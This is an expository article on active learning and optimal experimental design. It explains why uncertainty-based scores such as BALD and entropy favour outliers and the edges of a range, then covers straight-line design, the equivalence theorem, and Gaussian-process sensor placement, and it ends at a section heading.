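# Why uncertainty-driven learners query outliers and extreme inputs

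## How a learning system chooses its next question

In active learning, a machine learning system picks which examples someone should label, or which measurements someone should take, instead of training on whatever data are at hand. This is useful when raw inputs are easy to collect but labels are slow or expensive to get. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) gives the example of recorded speech, which is easy to collect, though marking every individual sound can take 400 times as long as playing the recording. Statisticians have long worked on much the same problem, called optimal experimental design, in which they choose experiments to run rather than examples to label.

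A learning system usually computes a score for every candidate input and queries the one with the highest score. Researchers call the scoring formula an acquisition function. The popular formulas measure how uncertain a model's prediction is, or how much the answer should reveal about the model, and they often work well. In a toy problem that Settles describes, with 400 points in two clouds, a classifier reached 70% accuracy after training on 30 random labels and 90% after training on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty. But the same formulas regularly select inputs that are of little use, such as those unlike anything the model will meet later or those whose labels no model could learn. In other problems they select inputs at the limit of the permitted range, which is sometimes a mistake and sometimes the right choice.

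### The loop, and where the candidates come from

In active learning, the system trains a model on a small labelled set, scores the candidates and sends the highest-scoring one to an oracle, the person or process that supplies the answer. The system adds the answered example to the training set, retrains the model and repeats the process until the labelling budget runs out or the model is accurate enough.

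In the most common setting, the system chooses its queries from a pool, a fixed set of unlabelled inputs that someone has already collected, such as web pages, photographs or molecules in a catalogue. In a variant, the system sees one input at a time and either queries or discards it. Every query from a pool is a real item, but a carelessly collected pool can contain many items that are irrelevant to the task.

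Without a pool, the system can compose any input. Settles reports that when Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters, many of the composed images were hybrids of several characters, with no symbol that the human labellers could recognise.

That problem disappears when the answer comes from an experiment. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls the query a design, meaning everything about the experiment that the experimenter controls, and the answer an outcome. The loop is otherwise the same. The learner chooses a design, runs the experiment and updates the model. Settles' example is a "robot scientist" that King and colleagues built in 2004 to work out metabolic pathways in yeast. Each query combined a yeast mutant with a mixture of chemicals to grow it in, and the label was whether the mutant thrived, so any mixture could produce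 a label. Choosing experiments by active learning cost a third as much in materials as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The choice is limited by the range of designs that the experimenter allows, and an extreme input is one at or near the end of that range.

### Least confidence, margin and entropy

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest family of methods, queries the input whose label the current model is least sure of. Suppose the model gives each possible label $y$ of an input $x$ a probability $P(y|x)$, and write $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ for the most probable label and the runner-up. Three measures are in common use:

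- Least confidence is $1 - P(\hat y_1|x)$, the model's own estimate of the chance that its best guess is wrong.
- Margin is $P(\hat y_1|x) - P(\hat y_2|x)$. Here a small value means high uncertainty, so the system queries the input with the smallest margin.
- Predictive entropy is $H[y|x] = -\sum_y P(y|x)\log_2 P(y|x)$, Shannon's measure of how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

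With two labels, the least confidence, margin and entropy rules all pick the input whose prediction is closest to 50/50. With three labels, they can pick different inputs. Suppose one input has predicted probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 40%, 30% and 30%. The margin rule picks the first because its top two labels are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy both pick the second, because its best guess is weaker and its probability is more spread out. When the outcome is a number, the natural measure of uncertainty is the variance of the prediction. For a bell-shaped prediction, entropy rises and falls with variance, so the two measures rank inputs the same way.

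All of these measures use only the final predicted probabilities, so two inputs with identical predictions get identical scores, even if the predictions have different causes.

### Expected information gain and BALD

A second family of scores is based on how much an answer would change the learner's beliefs. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to compare experiments when the purpose is, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* puts it, "simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon". The experimenter holds a probability distribution over some unknown quantity $\theta$. An outcome changes that distribution, and the information gained is the fall in its entropy. Since the outcome isn't known in advance, Lindley's criterion averages this gain over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability under the current model. This average is the expected information gain, or EIG.

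A single outcome can leave the experimenter less sure than before. Suppose someone gives 90% to one hypothesis and 10% to its rival (an entropy of 0.47 bits), and then sees a result nine times as probable under the rival. The two hypotheses now stand at 50/50, and the entropy has risen to 1 bit. But the information gain averaged over all outcomes is never negative. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, states that this average is zero exactly when the outcome and $\theta$ are independent, so that no result could change the experimenter's beliefs about $\theta$.

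This averaging has a weakness because its outcomes are simulated from the model that the experiment is supposed to improve. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) derived three such criteria, each for learning about something different, and remarked that all of them assume that the set of hypotheses is correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

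In machine learning, $\theta$ usually stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian learner keeps a whole distribution over parameter settings, weighting each by how well it fits the data $D$ seen so far. The expected information gain about the parameters from labelling $x$ is then

$$H[\theta|D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta|y,x,D]\big],$$

the entropy of the parameters now, minus their average entropy after the answer. ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the possible labels $y$.) As it stands the formula is hard to use. It calls for a fresh update of the model for every candidate and every possible label, so a pool of 10,000 images with ten classes needs 100,000 updates to choose a single query. And the entropy of a distribution over a great many parameters is itself very hard to compute.

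Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, got round both difficulties by turning the formula about. The expected gain is the average of $\log\,[\,p(\theta|y,x,D)\,/\,p(\theta|D)\,]$ over parameters and outcomes together. By Bayes' rule that ratio equals $p(y|x,\theta)\,/\,p(y|x,D)$, in which the distributions are over labels and not over parameters. Taking the average of the second ratio gives

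$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[y|x,D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y|x,\theta]\big].$$

The first term is the predictive entropy described earlier. The second is the entropy that would remain, on average, if one knew the right parameters. Both measure uncertainty only about the label, which is a single binary variable for a yes-or-no question, and neither requires a trial update. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement because the score is high where individual parameter settings make confident predictions that contradict one another. They still chose one query at a time, because finding the best whole set in advance is intractable in general and earlier theory had shown that the greedy choice can perform nearly as well.

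A small example shows what the second term does. Two inputs each have two possible labels, and the overall prediction is 50/50 for both. Least confidence, margin and predictive entropy each give both inputs the same score, which for predictive entropy is 1 bit.

For the first input, every plausible parameter setting gives 50%. The average entropy given the parameters is also 1 bit, so BALD is $1 - 1 = 0$. For the second, half of the plausible settings give 95% and the other half give 5%. Each setting's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so BALD is $1 - 0.29 \approx 0.71$ bits.

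The original form of the formula gives the same answers. Before the query, each half of the settings is equally likely to be right, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the parameters. Either label for the second input changes the probabilities to 95% and 5%, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.71 bits, to 0.29. A label for the first input leaves the probabilities unchanged, because both halves predicted it equally well.

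The identity is still commonly used. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses it to rank questions for a human expert about which variable causes which. The highest-ranked questions are those for which candidate causal graphs give confident but conflicting predictions of the expert's reply.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The two inputs in the example illustrate the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. More data could remove epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome and remains however much data one gathers. In the common reading of the BALD formula, predictive entropy is the total uncertainty, the average entropy given the parameters is the aleatoric part, and their difference, BALD, is the epistemic part.

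In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in which the distinction determines the result. With a pool of ordinary handwritten digits, an ensemble of three neural networks needed 185 labels to reach 90% accuracy when it chose queries by predictive entropy, and 155 when it used BALD, which they call mutual information. A single network using its own entropy needed 245. These savings are useful but modest. A second pool had 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones that could pass for more than one number. With this pool, a single network using its own entropy never got beyond about 50% accuracy. The team's own method, which scores an image by how much it differs from the training images, reached 70% with 240 labels, and BALD also did far better than the single network's entropy.

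The split into two parts needs some caution because BALD, though it can be useful for choosing queries, can be a poor estimate of how much predictive uncertainty would vanish with unlimited data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) demonstrates this on models simple enough for exact calculation. After only a few observations, the model simulates future data badly, and this error affects every term in the formula. BALD still chose better training data than predictive entropy did, even in set-ups where predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. The proposed explanation is that BALD tracks the gain from the next label more closely than the eventual gain, and a greedy learner chooses only the next label.

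The distinction does not affect the choice when the outcome is a signal plus noise of the same size everywhere, as with a thermometer that is equally imprecise at every temperature. The second term of the formula is then the same for all inputs, so ranking them by expected information gain gives the same order as ranking them by predictive entropy, a strategy that statisticians call maximum entropy sampling.

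### Three different things called outliers

People who complain that active learning "picks outliers" may mean any of three kinds of input, which the scores handle differently.

BALD tends to be high for inputs far from all the data, because the data constrain the plausible models only nearby, and their predictions spread apart further out. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) plot the score for a simple two-dimensional problem, where it rises with distance from the labelled points and peaks at a remote point. Predictive entropy is also high far from the data if it comes from averaging many models, but with a single neural network it can be high or low. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on the same data and found that, far from that data, the entropy could be high for one and low for another. *Understanding Softmax Confidence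 and Uncertainty* (2021) attributes this to the softmax layer, the last step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. This layer can learn to give middling values where classes overlap, but it does not become less confident far from the training data. Uncertainty sampling with a single network may therefore pass over a very strange input that BALD would choose.

Other inputs are isolated but sit on the decision boundary, the line where the prediction flips from one label to the other. Settles draws one isolated point on the boundary and another point slightly off it, surrounded by many others. Least confidence, margin and entropy all choose the isolated point because they peak on the boundary by definition, although labeling the other point would probably improve overall accuracy more. BALD can also choose the isolated point. If some plausible boundaries pass to its left and others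 to its right, the models predict different labels for it and its score is high. The traditional remedy is density weighting, which multiplies the score by a measure of how typical the input is.

Inputs whose labels are noise may also lie in dense regions of the data. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial data set with a block of such points on the decision boundary. Maximum entropy sampling did badly on it because the method doesn't separate noise from other uncertainty, while BALD did well. The two methods performed similarly on many of their real data sets, which they took as a sign that those data contained little noise. BALD's advantage also depends on the plausible models all predicting that the labels are noisy. A flexible model that has seen only a few random labels may fit them in several confident and incompatible ways, and BALD's formula then counts noise as something to learn.

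None of these scores includes a term for how often the model will meet inputs like $x$. The second input in the worked example scores 0.71 bits whether one in ten future inputs resembles it or one in a billion. Houlsby and colleagues counted this as a merit, since one may not know in advance where a model will be used, or may want it to do well at many tasks. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider it BALD's central fault. Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), scores an input by how much its label would reveal about predictions on a stated target distribution. A pool limits which inputs are eligible, but the system still queries the highest scorer among them, however rare it is. When the system composes its own queries, there is no pool, and if the score keeps rising with distance, the system will query at the limit of the permitted range.

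## Why the best measurements of a straight line lie at its ends

A straight line is the simplest model for which the score keeps rising with distance. Suppose an experimenter can choose a setting $x$ and believes that the reading $y$ equals $a + bx$ plus noise. Readings taken close together give little information about the slope $b$. For a line through the origin, an error of 1 in a reading at $x = 1$ changes the estimated slope by 1, while the same error at $x = 10$ changes it by only 0.1. Choosing $x$ to maximize expected information gain therefore favors distant settings.

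### The gain from one measurement

In Bayesian linear regression, the learner has a bell-shaped distribution over $a$ and $b$. This uncertainty makes its prediction at $x$ uncertain too, with variance $s^2(x)$, which I'll call the model variance. Each reading also contains noise, with variance $\sigma^2$.

The BALD formula takes the entropy of the reading and subtracts the entropy that would remain if $a$ and $b$ were known. A bell curve with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$. The reading has variance $s^2(x)+\sigma^2$, and with $a$ and $b$ known only $\sigma^2$ remains. The constants cancel, which leaves

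$$\text{gain}(x) = \tfrac12 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2(x)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

*Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) gives the same formula for a wider class of models. With constant noise, the setting with the largest variance again has the largest gain.

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance also be 1. The model variance is then $1 + x^2$, and the gain from a measurement at $x$ is $\tfrac12\ln(2+x^2)$ nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The gain is 0.35 nats at $x=0$, 0.55 at $x=1$, and 2.31 at $x=10$. For large $x$, every tenfold increase in $x$ adds about 2.3 nats. The gain always increases with distance from zero, so only the permitted range limits how far out the learner queries.

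Say the range runs from −10 to 10 and the learner measures at 10. That reading fixes the sum $a + 10b$ fairly well, but a higher intercept with a lower slope would explain it just as well as the reverse. Such combinations agree at $x=10$ and disagree most at $x=-10$. Updating the model gives a variance of $(101 - 20x + 2x^2)/102$, which is 4.9 at −10 and about 1 at both 0 and 10. So the next query goes to the opposite end, and the pattern continues:

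| Settings measured so far | Variance at −10 | Variance at 0 | Variance at 10 | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 101 | 1 | 101 | either end |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −10 |
| 10, −10 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.83 | either end |
| 10, −10, 10 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.45 | −10 |

The learner will never choose a setting inside the range, however long it runs, because the model variance at $x$ is always $\mathrm{Var}(a) + 2x\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) + x^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)$. This is an upward-opening parabola, so on any interval it is highest at one of the ends. With several inputs, the same argument leads to corners. *Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter on experimental design, says the best design for learning regression coefficients puts inputs "at the corners of the experimental region, for better or worse".

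### The readings do not affect the plan

The table lists no readings because the variances don't depend on them. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) conclude from this that an experimenter could write down the whole optimal sequence of settings without running the experiment.

What the variance does depend on is distance. If one fits the line by ordinary least squares to $n$ readings whose settings average $\bar x$, the model variance is

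$$s^2(x) = \sigma^2\left[\frac1n + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right],$$

so it grows with the squared distance from the middle of the data, relative to how widely the data are spread. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that the uncertainty formulas for several more elaborate models have this form as well: a squared distance from the training inputs, largely independent of the values measured there. For a model of this kind, "where am I most uncertain?" and "what is furthest from my data?" are nearly the same question.

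It also means a surprising result can't redirect the search. Suppose the readings at −10, 0 and 10 were 100, 0 and 100. No straight line comes near all three. But as long as the learner keeps the same model and the same assumed noise, it will still query an end of the range next.

### MacKay's three criteria

The three criteria that MacKay derived in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* differ in what the learner wants to gain information about.

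The first, total information gain, concerns all the parameters at once. It is the formula derived above, and Bickford Smith and colleagues identify it with what people now call BALD. According to a tutorial for Laplax, a software package for estimating neural network uncertainty, MacKay observed that this criterion is largest where the model's error bars are widest, provided the noise is the same everywhere. For a straight line, the error bars are widest at an end of the range.

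The second criterion counts only information about the true height of the line at one chosen point $u$. Its value is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, under the current model, between a reading at $x$ and the height at $u$. If the two are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and the reading gives no information about the height at $u$, however uncertain its outcome.

The third is the mean marginal information gain, which averages the second over a set of points of interest.

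Applying these to the unit-prior line greatly changes the first query. If only the height at $x=0$ matters, a measurement at 0 yields 0.35 nats and one at 10 yields 0.005, because a reading at 10 depends almost entirely on the slope, which doesn't affect the height at 0. If the points of interest are −1, 0 and 1, the mean marginal gain is highest, at 0.28 nats, for a first measurement near $x=2$ (or −2, by symmetry). That is outside the region of interest, but measuring even farther out lowers the gain slightly, to 0.24 at $x=10$.

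The fall is slight because, if the relationship really is a straight line, distant measurements are very useful for predicting nearby values. Two readings at −10 and 10 leave a model variance of 0.34 at $x=1$. Two readings at −1 and 1 leave 0.67, even though one of them was taken at $x=1$ itself. So the mean marginal gain takes relevance into account, but it gives little protection against a relationship that is straight near zero but bends further out. MacKay's warning about incorrect hypotheses fully applies here.

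According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, the mean marginal gain has received surprisingly little attention since 1992. Their method, EPIG, revives the idea but replaces the fixed list of target inputs with a distribution.

### D-optimal design and the equivalence theorem

Well before MacKay, statisticians had concluded from the precision of the estimates that the best measurements lie at the ends of the line. Each measurement contributes a row $(1, x_i)$ to a matrix $X$, and $X^{\mathsf T}X/\sigma^2$ is called the information matrix. A D-optimal design chooses the settings $x_i$ that maximise the determinant of this matrix. Equivalently, it minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of parameter values that the data leave plausible (Chau, Segers and colleagues, 2026, *cvxoptdes*).

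For a straight line, the determinant of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ is $n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$, which measures how spread out the inputs are. On a range from −1 to 1, putting half of the measurements at each end gives a slope estimate with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Spacing a large number of measurements evenly gives $3\sigma^2/n$, so it takes three times as many measurements to reach the same precision.

Calculating information gain leads to the same conclusion. With the unit priors, the total gain from a set of measurements is $\tfrac12\ln\det(I + X^{\mathsf T}X)$, where $I$ is the priors' contribution. For settings 10 and −10, the determinant is $3\times201=603$, so the total is 3.20 nats, with 2.31 from the first measurement and 0.89 from the second. Sloman and colleagues note that choosing queries one at a time in this way leads to the D-optimal design in the long run.

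The design that best estimates the parameters takes no readings in the middle of the range, yet it also minimises the largest model variance anywhere in the range. A design that does the latter is called G-optimal. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the two goals have the same solution in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (1960). Their theorem concerns designs stated as shares of the total effort, such as "half here, half there", and it provides a test for optimality. The standardised variance $d(x)$ is the model variance multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$, and at the optimum its largest value equals $k$, the number of parameters.

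For a straight line, $k=2$. With half of the effort at −1 and half at 1, the standardised variance is $d(x) = 1 + x^2$. It never exceeds 2, which it reaches at the ends, so the design passes. Even spacing gives $1+3x^2$, which reaches 4. Measuring only at the ends doesn't reduce precision in the middle, since $d(0)$ is 1 under both designs. The line's height at the centre is the average of its heights at the two ends, and readings there determine that average as well as readings anywhere else. The average of $d(x)$ over the range is also lower when the measurements are at the ends, at 1.33 compared with 2 for even spacing.

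In *Two More Criteria Equivalent to D-Optimality of Designs*, Kiefer (1962) added two criteria, based on regret about the whole fitted function, that also select the same design. So if the model is right, the case for measuring at the ends does not depend on the information formula alone.

The theorem has conditions. An experimenter can't take 3.4 measurements at a setting, so real designs have to round the shares, although this often loses little efficiency. In an example with 20 measurements, Chau and colleagues' rounded design was 99.6% as efficient as the ideal one. A learner that takes the highest-variance candidate at each step also only approximates the best design, as *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) acknowledges of its own method. Unequal noise matters more than either of these limits. Wong (1995), in *On the equivalence of D and G-optimal designs in heteroscedastic models*, showed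 that when the noise varies with the setting, the two kinds of design coincide only under very stringent conditions. If readings are much noisier at the ends than elsewhere, the ends may not be the best place to measure.

### A line fitted to a curve

The more serious objection is that the true relationship may not be a straight line. In 1959 the statisticians George Box and Norman Draper asked what happens to an optimal design when the true curve contains higher-order terms that the fitted polynomial omits. When the fitted model is a straight line, measuring only at the ends can't reveal curvature.

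If the true relationship is $y = x^2$ on the range from −1 to 1 and there is no noise, measurements at the two ends both return 1, so the fitted line is flat at a height of 1. It is wrong by 1 in the middle, and its mean squared error over the range is 0.53. Evenly spaced measurements would give a flat line at a height of one third, with a mean squared error of 0.09, the lowest possible for a straight line.

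Worse, the bad fit looks perfect, because the line goes exactly through both readings. If the readings are noisy, repeating both measurements a thousand times would narrow the error bars but not reveal the bad fit, because a straight line can always pass through two averages. A single measurement at $x=0$ would reveal it, but once the learner in the table has measured both ends, it rates the middle as the least informative place to measure.

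Sloman and colleagues tested the effect in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 queries each, with inputs from 0 to 100 and a quadratic curve as the true function. When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, choosing queries by information gain reduced the error faster than random sampling, though both methods ended up equally accurate. When it fitted a straight line, the chosen queries led to worse predictions than random ones. The damage increased with the mismatch between the line and the true curve.

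The queries don't depend on the readings, so the learner chose the same settings when the true relationship was more strongly curved, but those settings did more harm. Setting the model to assume ten times as much noise removed the disadvantage, but almost entirely because its predictions became vaguer and so conflicted less with the data. Another suggested remedy is to reserve some trials for exploration, an approach that designs for possibly wrong models apply more systematically.

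Random queries did better here only because the learner had ruled out curvature from the start. The learner that allowed for a quadratic term, or even an unnecessary cubic one, did better with chosen queries, so I would not read this as a case for random sampling.

### Models whose best measurements lie inside the range

The optimal settings change if the model allows for curvature. With $y = a + bx + cx^2$, measurements at only two settings give a determinant of zero, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two points. The D-optimal design on the range from −1 to 1 puts a third of the measurements at each end and a third in the middle. Its standardised variance is $3 - 4.5x^2(1-x^2)$, which equals 3, the number of parameters, at −1, 0 and 1 and is lower everywhere between them. By the equivalence theorem, this confirms that the design is D-optimal.

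Most of the measurements still go to the edge. Chau and colleagues work through a textbook problem in testing car engines, using a quadratic model with two inputs, spark advance and torque. The experimenter first removes the combinations at which the engine would not run or might be damaged, leaving 17 candidates on a grid. In the best design with 20 measurements, three are at the centre and the other 17 are at the outermost remaining combinations. The measurements at the centre are needed because the model is quadratic, but nothing in the model rules out the damaging settings, so a person had to exclude them in advance.

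When the outcome is yes or no, a learner may prefer the middle of the range to its ends. Suppose a part holds under any load below some threshold and breaks under any load above it, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A test at load $x$ then breaks the part with probability $x$. Because there is no noise, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the prediction, which is 1 bit at 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and zero at the two ends, where the result is the same for every possible threshold. The learner therefore does a binary search, testing the midpoint, discarding half of the interval and repeating. Ten tests narrow the threshold to 1/1,024 of the range, which would take 1,023 evenly spaced tests.

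Logistic regression replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual rise in the probability of a "yes", $p = 1/(1+e^{-(a+bx)})$. Each measurement contributes information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which shrinks rapidly once the answer is nearly certain. Measuring farther out still helps to determine the slope, but it also makes the answer more predictable. The best compromise for estimating both parameters is to split the measurements between the points where $p$ is about 18% and about 82%. Measuring at 0.7% and 99.3% instead would make the confidence region 6.7 times as large.

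The experimenter needs to know $a$ and $b$ to find those settings. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, meaning optimal for a particular guess at the parameters. Unlike with the straight line, the answers affect which settings are best, so a sequential learner can adapt its queries to them. Its first query may well be extreme. If it doesn't yet know whether the slope is positive or negative, the plausible models' predictions differ most far from the centre, and a label from there gives strong evidence of the direction. But a yes-or-no answer yields at most 1 bit, whereas the gain for the straight line had no upper limit. Once the direction is clear, the far settings lose their value and the queries move inward.

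*Measuring political sentiment on Twitter* (2012) similarly contrasts MacKay's rule of sampling where the variance is highest with the methods common in text classification, which look for points near the boundary between classes. It often advises adding some points spread across the whole input space, because queries at the boundary can undersample the rest.

With many inputs, however, a query can be both near the boundary and extreme. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) studies a robot that shows a person several possible movements and asks for a ranking. It models the person's preference as a weighted sum of the movements' features, which are limited to a ball of fixed size. Choosing movements by information gain favours those that the current estimate of the person's preferences can't separate, so that the answer is in doubt. It also favours movements that differ as much as the ball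 permits, so that the person can answer clearly. On a single scale of loads, the doubtful cases were all in the middle, but with many features they form a surface that stretches to the edge of the permitted region, and the most informative comparisons lie at its far ends.

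## Why sensors chosen by uncertainty end up at the edge of a region

A reading at the far end of a straight line is informative because the whole line has one slope. Temperatures in a building have no common slope, and a thermometer in one corner gives almost no information about the opposite corner. Even so, an engineer who puts each new thermometer where the model is most uncertain will place many of them along the walls. The variance at a location measures how unpredictable a reading there would be, not how much that reading would help to predict the rest of the building.

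### Gaussian processes and the greedy rule

The usual model for such problems is the Gaussian process, which assumes that the unknown values at any finite set of locations have a joint normal distribution. The kernel, $k(x,x')$, gives the covariance between the values at two locations, which is usually high for neighbours and falls towards zero with distance. The straight line with unit priors is a special case, with kernel $1 + xx'$.

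Once some sensors are in place, the model variance at $x$ is

$$s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^{\mathsf T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x.$$

Here $k(x,x)$ is the variance before any readings, $\mathbf{k}_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the sensors, $K$ holds the covariances among the sensors, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that the sensors remove. If the variance starts at 1, one noiseless sensor removes the square of its correlation with $x$, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 0.75. Far from every sensor, the variance of a distance-based model levels off at its starting value, while the straight line's variance grows without limit.

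Greedy entropy placement puts each new sensor where the variance given the earlier sensors is largest. As with BALD, choosing one at a time is a shortcut, here for finding the set of sensors with the highest joint entropy. The sensor readings do not affect the plan, as with the straight line. The criterion is still used in *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026), which places sensors by expected information gain. This is equivalent to maximizing joint entropy when the noise is constant.

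### How the border attracts sensors

The set of locations with the highest joint entropy is usually spread as far apart as possible, which pushes the sensors to the border of the region. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) object to this in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*. A sensor gives information about the area around it, and at the border part of that area lies outside the region, so part of the information is wasted.

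The same missing area explains why the variance is high at the edge. A location in the interior can have sensors on every side, while one at the edge has them on one side only, so there are fewer nearby readings to reduce its variance. Bånkestad and colleagues show that the effect gets worse with more dimensions, because a corner loses half of its neighbourhood along each one. The corner of a square keeps a quarter of its neighbourhood, and the corner of a six-dimensional box keeps 1/64. They drew 10,000 random sets of 15 measurement points in a square and found that the locations of highest variance were concentrated at the corners.

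Three sites in a row are enough to show the preference for the ends. Let each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the two ends, and no noise. The three sites tie for the first sensor. If it goes to one end, the variance is then 0.75 in the middle and 0.94 at the other end, so the second sensor goes there. The two ends are also the pair with the highest joint entropy. (If the tie-break happens to favour the middle, the greedy rule ends up with a worse pair by its own standard.)

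### Information about the places without sensors

Entropy placement has this fault even though it follows from a sensible aim, which is to leave as little entropy as possible at the sites without sensors. That remaining entropy equals the total entropy of all sites minus the joint entropy of the chosen ones. Since the total is fixed, minimizing the remaining entropy means choosing the set of sites with the highest joint entropy.

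Putting a sensor at a site also removes that site from the list of sites without one. If the temperature in a sealed cupboard is unrelated to that of any room, a sensor there takes a very uncertain site off the list but gives no information about the rooms. Greedy entropy placement may well choose the cupboard second, because the first sensor, placed elsewhere, leaves the cupboard's variance unchanged.

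Caselton and Zidek proposed a different criterion in 1984, and Krause and colleagues adopted it. It measures how much the sensors reduce the entropy of the other sites, compared with the entropy those same sites had before. This is the mutual information between the chosen sites $A$ and the rest:

$$\mathrm{MI}(A) = H[\text{rest}] - H[\text{rest}\,|\,A].$$

For a single site, the mutual information is half the natural log of the ratio of its current variance to the variance it would have if every other site had a sensor. The cupboard scores zero because sensors elsewhere would not reduce its variance. In the row of three, readings at both ends would reduce the middle's variance to 0.6, so the middle scores $\tfrac12\ln(1/0.6) = 0.26$ nats. An end's variance would fall only to 0.75 with readings at the other two sites, so an end scores 0.14 nats. Choosing by mutual information therefore puts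 the first sensor in the middle.

For two sensors, though, the ends are the best pair under mutual information as well. They score 0.26 nats, while the middle and one end score 0.14. Three sites leave too little room for the criteria to disagree about pairs. With five sites in a row, and the correlation still halving at each step, they do disagree:

| Sensors at | Joint entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Mean variance at the other three sites |
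|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 5th | 2.84 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 2nd and 4th | 2.81 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 2.69 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

Selecting sites by entropy still puts the sensors at the ends. If mutual information is used instead, each sensor goes one place further inward, where it has neighbours on both sides, and the predictions at the remaining sites improve.

### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

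Krause and colleagues also add one sensor at a time. Each step chooses the site $y$ with the largest value of

$$H[y\,|\,A] - H[y\,|\,\text{other sites without sensors}].$$

The first term is the entropy placement score. The second penalises a site that the others couldn't predict, and so favours central sites.

They prove that the result satisfies

$$\mathrm{MI}(\text{greedy}) \ge (1-1/e)(\mathrm{OPT}-k\varepsilon),$$

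where OPT is the best score possible with $k$ sensors and $1-1/e$ is about 63%. The proof relies on diminishing returns: a new sensor adds less to a large set than to a small one. It also needs the score not to fall as sensors are added, and this is not true in general. When every site has a sensor there is nothing left to predict, so the mutual information is zero.

The $\varepsilon$ accounts for this problem. If the sensors have some noise and the grid of possible sites is fine enough, adding a sensor to any set of up to $2k$ lowers the score by at most $\varepsilon$. The row of three sites is far too coarse for this. After choosing the middle site, the greedy rule has to add an end site, which lowers the score from 0.26 to 0.14, and 0.14 is only 56% of the best pair's score. On a small real problem, with up to five sensors and 16 possible sites, the greedy score was always within 5% of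 the best.

The guarantee applies to mutual information, not prediction error, and assumes the covariances are right. It also applies only when all the remaining sites matter. If the engineer wants information about one particular site, diminishing returns can fail. Krause and colleagues give an example with a target and two other variables, where the second variable is independent of the target but affects the first. The first alone gives 0.14 nats of information about the target and the second alone gives none, but together they give 0.35 nats, because reading the second helps remove an irrelevant disturbance from the first.

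### Temperatures and rainfall

Krause and colleagues tested the criteria on two sets of real measurements. The first was temperature readings from 46 sensors in an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. They used three days of readings to choose sites and the next two days for testing. The second was daily rainfall from 1949 to 1994 in 167 areas of Washington and Oregon. They used the first two thirds of this data to choose sites and the rest for testing. For each number of sensors, they predicted the values at the other sites and measured the error.

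On the temperature data, mutual information gave better predictions than entropy in almost all cases. On the rainfall data, entropy placement often needed several more sensors to reach the same accuracy as mutual information. The maps show far more sensors near the border with entropy placement.

In one test with 22 temperature sensors, however, mutual information favoured the top and bottom sides of the laboratory, where temperatures varied in the most complicated way, and left the centre without sensors. Variance was much lower almost everywhere than with entropy placement, but the centre remained uncertain.

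In a test on 111 of the rainfall areas, D-optimal design predicted a set of target sites slightly better than mutual information did, but it had the advantage of being given the target sites. Mutual information did better when the researchers used all 167 areas.

These comparisons used covariances that the researchers had estimated from data at every site. An engineer with no such data would need a pilot deployment or expert knowledge. Caselton and colleagues turned against mutual information in 1992 partly because it needs an accurate model of all the sites, while entropy needs one only at the chosen sites. Krause and colleagues reply that methods for estimating such models have improved. Their own results suggest that the model can matter a great deal. On the rainfall data, a model fitted to 20 sites that let the correlation pattern vary from place to place predicted better than a model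 fitted to 160 sites that used the same pattern everywhere.

### Minimising the average variance

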